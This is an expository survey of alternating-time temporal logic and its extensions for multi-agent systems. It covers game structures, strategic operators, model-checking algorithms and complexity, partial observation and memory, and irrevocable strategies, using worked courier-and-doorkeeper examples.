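# Strategic logics for multi-agent systems that adapt during execution

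## What ATL says agents can ensure (1997 to 2002)

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what agents can bring about when other agents act in the same system. The agents may be programs, robots, people or circuit components, and a system with several of them is a multi-agent system. An engineer writes a requirement in such a logic ("the controller can prevent collisions at the crossing, however the trains behave"), and an algorithm decides whether a model of the system meets it. The best-known strategic logic is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which the computer scientists Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman first presented at a conference in 1997. ATL describes a system whose rules stay fixed, but many real systems change while they run. Agents react to what has happened, switch plans, lose permissions, join and leave. Logicians have extended ATL in several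 ways to describe such changes, and the extensions build on its models, notation and method of checking.

### Game structures and strategies

The models went through three versions. As *Embedding ATL in STIT Logic* recounts, the first paper covered only turn-based games, in which a single agent governs each step. The second used alternating transition systems, where an agent chooses a set of possible next states and the system moves to the one state that all the chosen sets share. The third version gave the choices explicit labels. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), call it a concurrent game structure (a game structure, for short), and it has these parts:

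- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states;
- for each state, the basic propositions that are true there;
- for each agent in each state, at least one available action;
- a transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and each joint action (one available action per agent).

An example model has two agents, a courier and a doorkeeper, and three states: the courier is outside, in the hall, or inside. In every state the courier can go or wait, and the doorkeeper can open the door or keep it shut. From outside, the courier reaches the hall by going, whatever the doorkeeper does. From the hall, the courier gets inside only by going at the same moment as the doorkeeper opens the door; after any other joint action, the courier stays in the hall. Once inside, the courier stays there. With four joint actions in each of three states, the model has twelve transitions.

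*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) distinguishes three assumptions built into this definition. The first is that every coalition always has some joint action available. The second is that agents choose independently, so any available action of one group can be combined with any available action of a disjoint group. The third is that a joint action by all agents has exactly one possible outcome. These assumptions cause no problems in the courier model, but they can once a system can change, since a rule that removes actions may leave an agent with none.

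A history is the finite sequence of states visited so far. A strategy for an agent assigns to every history an action available in its last state. A coalition is any set of agents, including the empty set and the set of all agents, and a strategy for a coalition consists of one strategy for each member. The outcomes of that strategy from a given state are all the infinite runs that can result if the members follow it and the other agents act in any way. Suppose the courier starts outside and always goes. In one outcome, the courier reaches the hall and stays there forever because the doorkeeper never opens the door. In the others, the courier waits at the door for some number of steps and then gets in.

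### The operators

A formula of ATL combines basic propositions with "not", "or" and the strategic operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which must come directly before one temporal operator. On a run q₀, q₁, q₂, … the temporal operators mean the following:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds in q₁.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds in some state of the run, and φ holds in every state before it.
- φ R ψ ("release"): ψ holds in every state of the run, except that the obligation lapses after a state where φ holds.
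- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds in some state. This is short for "true U φ".
- G φ ("always"): φ holds in every state. This is short for "not F not φ".

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if coalition A has a strategy whose outcomes from that state all satisfy ψ. The same strategy must work for every outcome.

In the courier model, ⟨⟨courier, doorkeeper⟩⟩F inside is true outside because the courier can go twice and the doorkeeper can open the door at the second step. The formula ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F inside is false outside because the doorkeeper may keep the door shut forever. The doorkeeper alone cannot ensure F inside either, since the courier may never set off. But the doorkeeper can keep the courier out, so ⟨⟨doorkeeper⟩⟩G ¬inside is true outside and in the hall. With the empty coalition, the operator describes what happens whatever the agents do. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(hall R ¬inside) is true outside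 because the courier cannot get inside without having been in the hall first.

If a coalition cannot ensure something, it does not follow that the remaining agents can ensure the opposite, although they can in the case of getting inside in the courier model. Laroussinie's 2010 survey shows why with rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 has no action that guarantees a win in the next state, and player 2 has no action that guarantees player 1 will not win. If either player fixes an action in advance, the other can choose one that prevents the desired result. Alur and colleagues therefore have a separate notation, ⟦A⟧ψ, for "A cannot prevent ψ", which is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ.

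Because of the same feature, release cannot be defined from the operators in the 2002 definition of ATL, which were next, always and until. In the logic of single runs, φ R ψ means that either ψ holds forever, or ψ holds up to and including a moment at which φ holds. In ATL, a coalition may have a strategy under which some outcomes meet the first condition and others the second, with the opponents deciding which, so the coalition can ensure the release condition without being able to ensure either part by itself. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) proves that release is not definable by constructing an infinite sequence of pairs of states. In the second state of each pair, one player has an extra action that lets it ensure a release condition it cannot ensure in the first. Yet the two states of the i-th pair satisfy the same formulas of length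 up to i that use only next, always and until, so no single formula without release can express the condition on all the pairs. In turn-based structures, where the opponents can ensure whatever the coalition cannot prevent, release can be defined from the other operators.

### Its neighbours: CTL, coalition logic and ATL*

ATL extends computation tree logic (CTL), which engineers had used since the 1980s to verify hardware and programs. CTL has the same temporal operators but only two quantifiers to put in front of them, E ("on some run") and A ("on every run"), and both are special cases of ATL's strategic operator. E is ⟨⟨all agents⟩⟩, because all the agents together can choose any run. The empty coalition has no choices to make and can ensure only what holds on every run, so A is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩. In a structure with a single agent, ATL and CTL coincide.

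CTL can express what all agents can achieve together and what will happen whatever they do, but not what some of them can ensure regardless of the others. Alur and colleagues give an example from a real verification project, the protocol that kept memory consistent between the processors of the Gigamax. The engineers wanted no processor to be locked out of a memory cell permanently. In CTL they could require only that it always be possible for processor a to read and write eventually, which is satisfied even if a needs all the other processors to cooperate. The ATL version replaces E with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩, which requires that a can get access whatever the others do.

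Following Alur and colleagues, a logic is as expressive as another if every formula of the second has an equivalent in the first, meaning a formula true in the same states of every game structure. It is strictly more expressive if, in addition, some formula of the first has no equivalent in the second. Every CTL formula is an ATL formula, up to notation, so ATL is as expressive as CTL. We can show that it is strictly more expressive by changing the rule in the hall so that the courier gets inside by going, whatever the doorkeeper does. The possible steps stay the same (from the hall, the next state can still be the hall or inside), and CTL formulas depend only on the possible steps, so each of them keeps its truth value. But ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F inside changes from false to true, so no CTL formula is equivalent to it.

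Coalition logic is the part of ATL that looks one step ahead. Marc Pauly developed it independently of hardware verification, for analysing voting procedures and methods of fair division. In Pauly (2001), *Logic for Social Software*, the formula [C]φ means that the group C has a joint strategy for bringing about a next state where φ holds, which in ATL is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ. The underlying notion comes from the theory of social choice: a coalition is *effective* for a set of states if it can guarantee that the outcome lies in that set, as *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) puts it. Goranko (2024), in *Logic-based specification and verification of multi-agent systems*, lists the principles from which, together with ordinary propositional logic, every valid formula of coalition logic follows:

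- Every coalition can ensure something trivially true, and none can ensure a contradiction.
- If a coalition can ensure φ, and φ implies ψ, it can ensure ψ.
- If two coalitions with no member in common can ensure φ₁ and φ₂ respectively, together they can ensure both at once.
- If the empty coalition cannot ensure ¬φ (so φ is a possible next outcome), all agents together can ensure φ.

The third principle depends on agents being independent and the fourth on each joint action having a single outcome, so a logic for systems that lack either property has to give up the corresponding principle. The third principle also holds in only one direction. In the hall, the courier and the doorkeeper can ensure "inside" together, but neither can ensure anything alone that would combine to give this result, since each controls only half of the required joint action.

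Laroussinie and colleagues point out that the next-step fragment is strictly less expressive than ATL, because a formula's length limits how far ahead it can look. Yet whenever an ATL formula is true in one model and false in another, some next-step formula also distinguishes the two. Both results hold because expressiveness here requires one formula that works for every structure, which is a stronger requirement than distinguishing two given models.

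ATL* extends ATL by letting one strategic operator govern any combination of temporal conditions. For example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F p ∧ F q), "A can ensure that p happens and that q happens", and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G F p, "A can ensure that p happens again and again", are formulas of ATL* but not of ATL.

### Checking a formula by machine

Model checking is based on a single function, Pre(C, T), which gives the set of states from which a coalition C can force the next state into a set of target states T. A state belongs to Pre(C, T) if C has a joint action that leads to a state in T whatever joint action the remaining agents take. In the courier model, Pre({courier, doorkeeper}, {inside}) contains the hall and the inside, but Pre({courier}, {inside}) contains only the inside, because neither of the courier's actions in the hall gets the courier inside when the door is shut.

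Longer-range abilities reduce to this one step. C can ensure F φ exactly if φ holds now, or C can force a next state from which it can still ensure F φ. C can ensure G φ exactly if φ holds now and C can force a next state from which it can still ensure G φ. Each of these equivalences has the ability in question on both sides, so the algorithm computes the set of states by repeated approximation:

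1. List the subformulas of the given formula, the innermost first, and work out for each the set of states where it is true. Propositions come straight from the model, "not" is the complement of a set and "or" is a union.
2. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ, return Pre(C, T), where T is the set of φ-states.
3. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ), start with the empty set Z. In each round, replace Z by the ψ-states together with those φ-states that lie in Pre(C, Z). Stop when Z no longer grows.
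4. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ, start with the set Z of all states. In each round, replace Z by the φ-states that lie in Pre(C, Z). Stop when Z no longer shrinks.

"Release" works like "always", except that a state where both conditions hold may stay in the set whatever comes next. A fixed point of an operation is a set that the operation leaves unchanged. The loop for "until" computes the smallest fixed point of its operation, and the loop for "always" computes the largest. Both loops must end when the number of states is finite. They run as follows on the courier model.

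| Round | ⟨⟨courier, doorkeeper⟩⟩F inside | ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F inside | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | outside, hall, inside |
| 1 | inside | inside | outside, hall |
| 2 | hall, inside | inside (stable) | outside |
| 3 | outside, hall, inside | | none |
| 4 | unchanged (stable) | | unchanged (stable) |

In the last column, the hall drops out of the set in round 2 because the two agents might get the courier inside from there. The outside drops out in round 3, leaving the set empty, because it leads to the hall. For ⟨⟨doorkeeper⟩⟩G ¬inside, the set remains {outside, hall} because the doorkeeper can keep the courier in the hall by shutting the door.

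The first column also gives a winning strategy. Each state was added to the set in a particular round because some joint action leads from it into the previous round's set. The coalition wins by taking that action whenever it is in that state. This strategy depends only on the current state, and the same reasoning explains why memoryless strategies suffice for every ATL formula on a finite structure.

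### What the check costs

Alur and colleagues showed that the check takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. To get there they turn the simultaneous game into one with alternating moves: at a state the coalition picks a joint action, and then the opponents pick among the states to which it can lead. States of the first kind need one good continuation, those of the second kind need all continuations to be good. Reachability in such AND–OR graphs is a standard example of a P-complete problem, one among the hardest that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and so ATL model checking is P-complete too, even for one fixed formula. (For a fixed CTL formula, plain reachability in a graph is enough, which takes only a logarithmic amount of memory on a machine that may guess.)

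Model-checking time proportional to the number of transitions can still be long, because when each agent has at least two actions, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the hall has thirty doorkeepers who must all open at once, it has 2³¹ joint actions, more than two billion, although the model still has only three states. A single test can replace the list of joint actions: if the courier goes and all the doorkeepers open, the next state is inside, and otherwise it is the hall. Laroussinie and colleagues call a structure implicit if a sequence of such if-then tests defines its transitions.

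On an implicit structure, even a single application of Pre is hard, because it requires finding a joint action for the coalition that leads to the target whatever the other agents do. There may be exponentially many joint actions to consider and exponentially many replies to each. The full check needs polynomially many of these steps, and Laroussinie and colleagues proved it Δ3P-complete. Jamroga and Dix had earlier placed it one level lower because they treated the absence of a strategy for one side as a strategy for the other, an inference that rock-paper-scissors refutes. For alternating transition systems the class is Δ2P, because the coalition's chosen sets already show where the system can go next, so there is no need to search through the replies.

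The thirty-doorkeeper problem is no harder than before, but its input is now exponentially shorter, and complexity measures time against the length of the input. A complexity result for a strategic logic therefore means little unless we know how its models are written down. Alur and colleagues also warn that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of the description an engineer writes. Ten yes-or-no variables, for example, give 1,024 states.

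Each of the complexity classes that come up for ATL and its extensions contains the one below it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. No one has proved that the lower classes differ from one another, though most computer scientists assume they do.

- **P**: solvable in polynomial time. ATL, with every joint action listed.
- **NP**: a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. One step of Pre on an alternating transition system.
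- **Δ2P**: polynomial time with an NP oracle, meaning that the algorithm may put questions to an imaginary device that solves an NP problem at once. Δ3P is the same with a stronger device, one that answers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against all replies?"
- **PSPACE**: a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. ATL under strong fairness, which leaves out runs where an agent has some option again and again but takes it only finitely often.
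- **EXPTIME** and **EXPSPACE**: exponential time, and exponential memory. Rybakov and Shkatov (2018), in *Complexity and Expressivity of Branching- and Alternating-Time Temporal Logics*, show that deciding whether *any* structure makes an ATL formula true is EXPTIME-complete even if the formula contains only one basic proposition.
- **2EXPTIME**: time bounded by 2 to the power of an exponential. ATL*, whichever way the transitions are written.
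- **Nonelementary**: no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time.
- **Undecidable**: no algorithm answers correctly in all cases. ATL, if agents see only part of the current state but remember everything they have seen.

The double exponential in the complexity of ATL* model checking comes from the length of the formula, and formulas are usually short. For formulas of bounded length, ATL* model checking is also P-complete.

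### Three senses of adaptation

A system adapts when an agent's choice depends on the history, when an agent replaces its strategy, or when the system itself changes. Plain ATL partly captures each of these.

ATL strategies are functions of the history, so they can depend on the past, but memoryless strategies suffice for every ATL formula. Suppose the courier has to stay outside for one step and be in the hall after the next. The courier must first wait and then go, which are different actions in the same state, so no memoryless strategy works. ATL* can express this task as a single goal, ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩(X outside ∧ X X hall), which requires memory. In ATL the task has to be split into two goals, as in ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩X(outside ∧ ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩X hall). Each needs only a memoryless strategy, and the courier switches strategies between them. Histories also record only states, not actions. If the doorkeeper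 opens the door while the courier is waiting in the hall, nobody moves, so the history is the same as if the door had stayed shut. For the courier to learn the doorkeeper's habits, the model needs more states.

Strategies get replaced where one strategic operator is nested inside another. Evaluated outside, the formula ⟨⟨doorkeeper⟩⟩G(¬inside ∧ ⟨⟨courier, doorkeeper⟩⟩F inside) means that the doorkeeper can keep the courier out forever while, at every moment, the two of them are able to get the courier in. This sounds contradictory, but it is true in the courier model because the inner operator lets the doorkeeper choose a new strategy, regardless of the one the outer operator fixed. Every nested strategic operator in ATL works this way. ATL therefore allows agents to change their strategies at any time, but has no way to commit them to the ones they chose.

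ATL offers least for reasoning about changes to the system. Alur and colleagues consider a program that can set a variable y to true, and a variant in which it has lost this action in the initial state. The formula "the program can make y true in the next state" holds in the initial state of the first structure but fails in that of the second. Similarly, if the doorkeeper loses the action of opening, the hall leads only to itself, Pre({courier, doorkeeper}, {inside}) shrinks to the inside alone, and ⟨⟨courier, doorkeeper⟩⟩F inside becomes false both outside and in the hall. The analyst has to compare two models to see this, because no ATL formula expresses "after the doorkeeper loses this action, the two can no longer ensure it". A modeller who foresees a change can build it into the states, with three states in which the door works, three in which it has jammed, and transitions from the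 first group to the second. Each further independent change doubles the number of states again, and any change the modeller did not foresee is missing from the model.

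## How much of the past a strategy may use (from 2003)

An agent can adapt by acting differently after different histories, even if the rules of the system never change. Whether this helps depends on the goal and on how much the agent can observe. When every agent sees the whole current state, memory makes no difference in ATL, but it does in ATL*. When agents see only part of the state, memory makes a difference in ATL too, and model checking becomes much harder.

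### Memory under full observation

In a strategic formula of ATL, "next" and "until" require the coalition to reach certain states (a reachability game), and "always" requires it to stay within certain states (a safety game). "Release" gives a safety game that ends if the obligation lapses. As the examples of the courier and the doorkeeper showed, a memoryless strategy is enough to win a reachability game. It is also enough in a safety game, because every state in the largest fixed point has a joint action that keeps the system inside the fixed point, and the coalition can take that action whenever the system is in that state.

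*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) extends the argument to nested formulas. Vester replaces the innermost strategic subformula with a new proposition that is true in the same states, and repeats this until no strategic operator is left. So if memory makes no difference to any single operator, it makes no difference to the whole formula.

ATL* goals can require memory. Suppose agent a is in a hub with two branches. Going left leads to the only state where p holds, going right leads to the only state where q holds, and each state leads straight back to the hub. A memoryless strategy takes the same branch every time, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F p ∧ F q) is false in the hub if a is limited to memoryless strategies. One bit of memory makes the formula true. The bit starts at 0, a sets it to 1 when it first goes left, and a goes right on every later visit to the hub.

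Vester models a strategy with finite memory as a machine with k memory values. At each step the machine chooses an action based on the current state and memory value, then updates the value. Memoryless strategies are the case k = 1. For every k there is a goal that requires k values: the agent has to wait k − 1 times in the same state and then go, so that p holds after exactly k steps. With fewer values, the agent either goes too early or returns to an earlier memory value and waits forever. More memory can also make a true formula false. For example, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F p ∧ F q) is true in the hub for memoryless strategies but false once a has one bit of memory.

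Under full observation, finite memory suffices for every ATL* goal. The standard algorithm shows why:

1. Translate the temporal condition into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state and keeps track of what matters for the condition. For F p ∧ F q, it records which of p and q have already occurred.
2. Combine the automaton with the game structure, so that each position of the new game consists of a state of the system and a state of the automaton.
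3. Solve the new game as a parity game. Each position carries a number, and the coalition wins a run if the lowest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

In a parity game, a memoryless strategy wins if any strategy does. In the original system, the coalition uses the automaton's state as its memory. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which is why ATL* model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete with perfect recall. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026), which adds conditions on long-run average payoffs to ATL*, confirms that the complexity is the same with finite memory, because finite-memory and perfect-recall strategies can ensure the same ATL* goals.

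With memoryless strategies, ATL* model checking is only PSPACE-complete. A memoryless strategy is a list of one action per state, so an algorithm can try each strategy in turn and check whether all the runs it allows satisfy the condition, using polynomial memory. This check is already PSPACE-hard, and it is the same problem as ATL* model checking for the empty coalition, so the full problem is PSPACE-hard too.

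For a long time, ATL* had no model checker of its own. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, present one that handles perfect recall under full observation, for both infinite and finite runs. The tool represents sets of states and transitions as decision diagrams, which are often much smaller than explicit lists. They compared it with MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of the established model checker MCMAS that can check ATL* formulas because it covers a richer logic. The test system was a scheduler, and the formula required each process to have a strategy ensuring that it never waits forever. With two processes, MCMAS-SL[1G] was faster (0.15 seconds against 0.94), but with six processes and 257 states it took almost 17 hours, compared with 21 seconds for ATL*AS.

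Runs that end are easier to check because a simpler kind of automaton is enough. ATL*AS took less than an hour and a half to check whether a coalition can drive a counter to its maximum, on a model with over three million states. A version that lists the states one by one took more than 27 hours on a model with fewer than 500,000. Long formulas are still hard to check. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli checked whether a coalition can reach n targets one after another on a model with about 1,000 states. The time grew exponentially from n = 12, and at n = 19 every program they used to build the automaton ran out of resources.

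### What an agent can observe

To model partial observation, we give each agent i an observation relation ∼ᵢ, which holds between two states if i cannot tell them apart. The agent must have the same available actions in both states, since otherwise it could tell them apart by its options. Two histories look the same to an agent if they have the same length and the agent cannot tell their states apart at any position. The agent therefore always knows how many steps have passed.

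A uniform strategy chooses the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. These situations are states if the strategy is memoryless and histories if it has perfect recall.

In the start state of an example with a host and a visitor, the host lights a red or a green lamp. The visitor sees the colour and then enters a dark room with a red and a green button. Pressing the button that matches the lamp opens a door, and pressing the other locks it for good. The model has seven states: start, red lamp, green lamp, dark-red, dark-green, open and locked. The visitor can distinguish every pair of states except dark-red and dark-green.

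Under a memoryless uniform strategy, the visitor presses the same button in both dark states, so the host can defeat the strategy from the start state by lighting the lamp that doesn't match that button. With perfect recall, the visitor can remember the lamp's colour and press the matching button. The formula ⟨⟨visitor⟩⟩F open is therefore false in the start state for memoryless strategies and true for perfect recall. Since this is a plain ATL formula, memory matters under partial observation even in plain ATL.

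In the dark room, we also have to decide which states a strategy must succeed from. *Objective ability* requires a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state. *Subjective ability* requires one that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. For a coalition, these are the states that at least one member cannot distinguish from the actual one. In dark-red, the strategy "press red" gives the visitor objective ability, but it fails in dark-green, so the visitor lacks subjective ability.

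| Truth of ⟨⟨visitor⟩⟩F open | start | red lamp | dark-red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation | true | true | true |
| Memoryless uniform, objective | false | true | true |
| Memoryless uniform, subjective | false | true | false |
| Perfect-recall uniform, objective | true | true | true |
| Perfect-recall uniform, subjective | true | true | false |

The bottom right entry is correct because the standard definition starts a new history at each strategic operator, so even a visitor with perfect recall who has reached the dark room cannot use the earlier sight of the lamp. Logics with memoryful quantification keep the earlier history.

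Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, prefers subjective ability because it captures knowing how to play. For example, a bridge player wants a plan that wins against every hand the opponents may hold. Under subjective ability, ATL can also express that agent a knows φ, as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(false U φ). For goals without nested strategic operators, a tool for one kind of ability can also check the other. To check subjective ability with a tool for objective ability, we add an initial state from which the environment picks any of the states the agent considers possible. To check objective ability with a tool for subjective ability, we add an initial state that leads only to the actual initial state.

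Kurpiewski's main example is coercion in elections. A voter chooses candidate 1 or 2, then either gives a coercer proof of the vote or refuses. The coercer then decides whether to punish the voter. The coercer learns the vote only from the proof, but can still ensure that the voter either votes for candidate 1 or is punished. The strategy is to punish everyone who does not hand over proof of a vote for candidate 1. It is uniform, and it means the coercer also punishes those who voted for candidate 1 but refused to prove it.

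The step-by-step method for ATL relies on equivalences that reduce a long-range ability to forcing a next state where the coalition still has it. Partial observation breaks these equivalences. In the table's subjective rows, the visitor can ensure F open from the red lamp, but the next state is dark-red, where the visitor can no longer ensure it. With memoryless strategies, the equivalence also fails in the other direction. The start has two possible next states, and the visitor can ensure F open from each, but no single memoryless strategy works for both. Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues point out that the failure of these equivalences makes it much harder to build winning strategies incrementally.

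### Four kinds of strategy and what they cost

Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, studied agents with limited memory as a realistic compromise with reasonable complexity. His classification uses two letters. The first is I for full observation or i for partial observation, and the second is R for perfect recall or r for no recall. ATL_ir, for example, is ATL with memoryless uniform strategies.

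These restrictions apply only to the coalition in the formula, while its opponents may still act as if they saw and remembered everything. In *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, Zhang, Song and Chen (2018) give the example of self-driving cars with limited sensors. If some of the cars can reach a goal against all-seeing opponents, they can also reach it against the real ones. If they cannot, they might still reach it against the real ones, because the check overestimates the other cars. Zhang and colleagues therefore attach a fixed kind of strategy to each agent in the model. As long as no agent combines partial observation with perfect recall, checking ATL on such models is in PSPACE and checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete.

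For ATL_ir, an algorithm can guess a strategy and check it:

1. Guess one action for each coalition member and each set of states that the member cannot tell apart.
2. Delete all transitions that do not follow these choices.
3. Check whether every remaining run satisfies the goal, starting from each state that the coalition considers possible.

The guess is short and the check takes polynomial time, so checking a formula with a single strategic operator is in NP. For a nested formula, the algorithm starts with the innermost operator and solves one such NP problem for each operator and state, which puts the whole problem in Δ2P. Jamroga and Dix proved that it is also Δ2P-hard, by a reduction from chains of satisfiability problems in which each problem may depend on the answers to earlier ones. This corrected their earlier claim and matched Schobbens's expectation.

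ATL model checking is undecidable when agents have perfect recall and partial observation. Alur and colleagues announced this result, citing an unpublished communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, and for years other researchers cited it without a published proof. Dima and Ţiplea published one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). For any Turing machine, they build a game structure with three agents in which ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true if and only if the machine never halts when started on an empty tape. No algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide this formula on all such structures.

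A finite game structure cannot store an unlimited tape in its states. Dima and Ţiplea instead spread the tape over many possible runs. Agent 3 decides which run happens, and each run represents one cell of the tape or a separator between two cells. Taken together, the states that these runs have reached at a given moment show the whole tape, and there are more of them at each step. Agents 1 and 2 have to update the tape correctly without knowing which run they are in. When the machine writes a symbol, switches to a new control state and moves right, the update works as follows:

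1. On the run for the cell under the head, agent 1 has to choose the action that stands for the machine's transition. Any other action leads to an error state, where ok is false. The correct one writes the new symbol.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this run from the one for the separator to its right, and so has to choose the same action there. The separator then holds the transition for one step.
3. On the separator's run, agent 2 now has to choose that action as well.
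4. Agent 2 cannot tell the separator's run from the one for the next cell, and so takes the same action there. The head moves to that cell in its new control state.

The two agents swap roles for a move to the left. If the machine halts, there is no correct action in step 1 and the error is unavoidable. If it never halts, the agents can avoid the error forever by simulating the machine and counting steps. Each agent could do this with a simple program, so the problem would remain undecidable even if we allowed only strategies that a computer can execute.

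Limiting agents to finite memory does not make the problem decidable either, as long as the memory may be of any size. In Vester's proof, two agents each receive a signal at most once, at a time that a third agent chooses. An agent that receives the signal after round v must output the v-th configuration of a Turing machine, meaning its tape, head position and control state. The third agent can catch mistakes by signalling both at once, in which case their outputs must match, or one round apart, in which case the second output must be the successor of the first. If the machine eventually repeats a configuration, the two agents can win with finite memory. Otherwise they can win only with infinite memory, and no algorithm can decide in general which case holds.

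All the entries in the following table except "undecidable" are completeness results.

| Observation | Memory | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | none, or at most k values | P | PSPACE |
| Full | any finite amount, or perfect recall | P | 2EXPTIME |
| Partial | none, or at most k values | Δ2P | PSPACE |
| Partial | any finite amount, or perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

### Ways round undecidability

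One option is to fix in advance the number k of memory values each coalition member may use. The guess-and-check method still works, but it guesses a machine with k memory values for each member instead of a list of actions. Vester's bounds hold when the number of agents is fixed and k itself, not its number of digits, counts towards the input size. Two values are enough for the visitor in the dark room. But a coalition with no winning strategy using k values may have one using k + 1, and by the undecidability result no algorithm can compute a value of k after which it is safe to stop trying. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone use bounded recall to approximate perfect recall, with a third truth value for cases the approximation cannot settle. When their algorithm returns "true" or "false", that answer is also correct for perfect recall.

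We can also limit how long the description of a strategy may be. NatATL, a logic from 2017, covers *natural strategies*, which are lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Its strategic operator includes a bound on the size of the list. Kurpiewski gives the example ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩≤10 F ticket, which means that a customer can get a ticket by following a strategy of size at most 10. This is a more useful requirement for a ticket machine than plain ability, since most customers could not follow a plan with thousands of cases.

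Other researchers keep perfect recall and restrict who observes what. In Dima and Ţiplea's construction, each of the two agents sees something that the other does not, and information travels along the tape because the pairs of runs that one agent cannot tell apart differ from the other's. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, rule this out by requiring hierarchical observation, meaning that the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. Model checking ATL\* is then decidable. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, mention a different restriction that allows only public actions, which all agents can see.

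Even for memoryless uniform strategies, there can be too many possible strategies for an exact check to be practical. Jamroga and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on the truth value of a formula. The upper bound assumes that the coalition can observe everything. If the coalition fails even then, the formula is false. The lower bound is a fixed-point computation with a stricter next-step operator, under which agents commit to their choices across states they cannot tell apart. If the lower bound is true, so is the formula. If the two bounds differ, they do not determine whether the formula is true. Kurpiewski's tool STV combines these bounds with other methods, including a search that drops a partial strategy when it finds a better one. In tests on bridge, drone teams and voting systems, STV determined whether formulas were true on some models with millions of states.

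Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli approximate partial observation in another way. They used ATL*AS to model an attack on five servers with two defenders who share a budget. The defenders cannot see everything the attacker does, but the model-checking tool assumes full observation. The model therefore gives each defender a suspicion level for each server, based on what the defender has found by monitoring it, and this level determines which responses are available. The tool checked models with over a million states in less than an hour. It also found the smallest budget with which the defenders can ensure that a given server is not compromised at the end of ten steps. This was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule for raising suspicion. These budgets may be too low for real defenders, because in the model the choice among available responses can still depend on facts hidden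 from the defenders.

Ferrando and Malvone check part of the formula while the system is running. They first extract the parts of the model where agents have full observation and use MCMAS to find which subformulas hold there. A monitor then checks the rest of the formula, with the strategic operators removed, against the actual run. It returns "true" if every continuation of the run satisfies the remaining condition, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise.

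A single run reveals little about what a particular coalition can ensure. "True" means that all the agents together can achieve the goal, since they have just done so, and "false" means only that the agents can act in a way that misses it. If the courier waits in the first step, a monitor for X hall reports "false", although the courier could have gone. "False" therefore does not prove that all the agents together cannot achieve the goal, contrary to the paper's soundness theorem. Ferrando and Malvone tested their method on 10,000 random models at each of several levels of partial observation, and the monitor reached a verdict in more than 80% of cases. They had no collection of realistic models to test it on.

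## Keeping a strategy or choosing again (2007 to 2010)

A nested strategic operator in ATL lets its coalition choose a strategy afresh. A model with one agent, a, and two states is enough to show what this does to the meaning of a formula. In state s, where p holds, a can stay or leave. Leaving leads to state t, where p fails and a has to remain forever. Consider this formula in s:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬p)

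The formula means that agent a can keep p true forever while always being able to make it false at the next step. It is true in ATL, because the outer operator selects the strategy "always stay" and the inner operator lets agent a select "leave" instead at every moment. But an agent that follows "always stay" never leaves, so if the first strategy is binding, the agent can no longer make p false. If the agent commits to leaving instead, it cannot keep p true, so the formula is false under either commitment.

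*Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, 2007) gives a practical example in which an agent *a* wants to be able to get control of a shared resource whenever it needs it. In the model, *a* can use the resource only once. The ATL formula for "*a* can ensure that *a* is always able to get control next" is still true at the start, because *a* can preserve that ability forever by never using the resource.

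### Commitment as a change of model

In their alternative, ATL with irrevocable strategies (IATL), formulas look the same as in ATL. To evaluate ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ in a state q of a model M, we proceed as follows:

1. Choose a memoryless strategy f for the coalition C.
2. Form a new model, M†f, in which each member of C has only one action in each state, the one that f prescribes. Everything else stays as it was.
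3. Check that ψ holds on every run of M†f from q. Evaluate any strategic operators inside ψ in M†f as well.

ATL differs only at the end of step 3, where it evaluates the inner operators in M. The two logics therefore agree on all formulas without nested operators. Step 2 is an update, an operation that turns one model into another in which we evaluate the rest of the formula. This update removes actions but leaves each agent at least one, so the result is still a game structure.

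One agent's commitment can give another agent an ability. In the courier model, when the courier is outside, ⟨⟨doorkeeper⟩⟩G⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F inside is false in ATL, because the inner operator requires the courier to succeed even if the doorkeeper keeps the door shut. The formula is true in IATL because the doorkeeper can commit to opening the door at every step, and in the updated model the courier gets inside by going twice.

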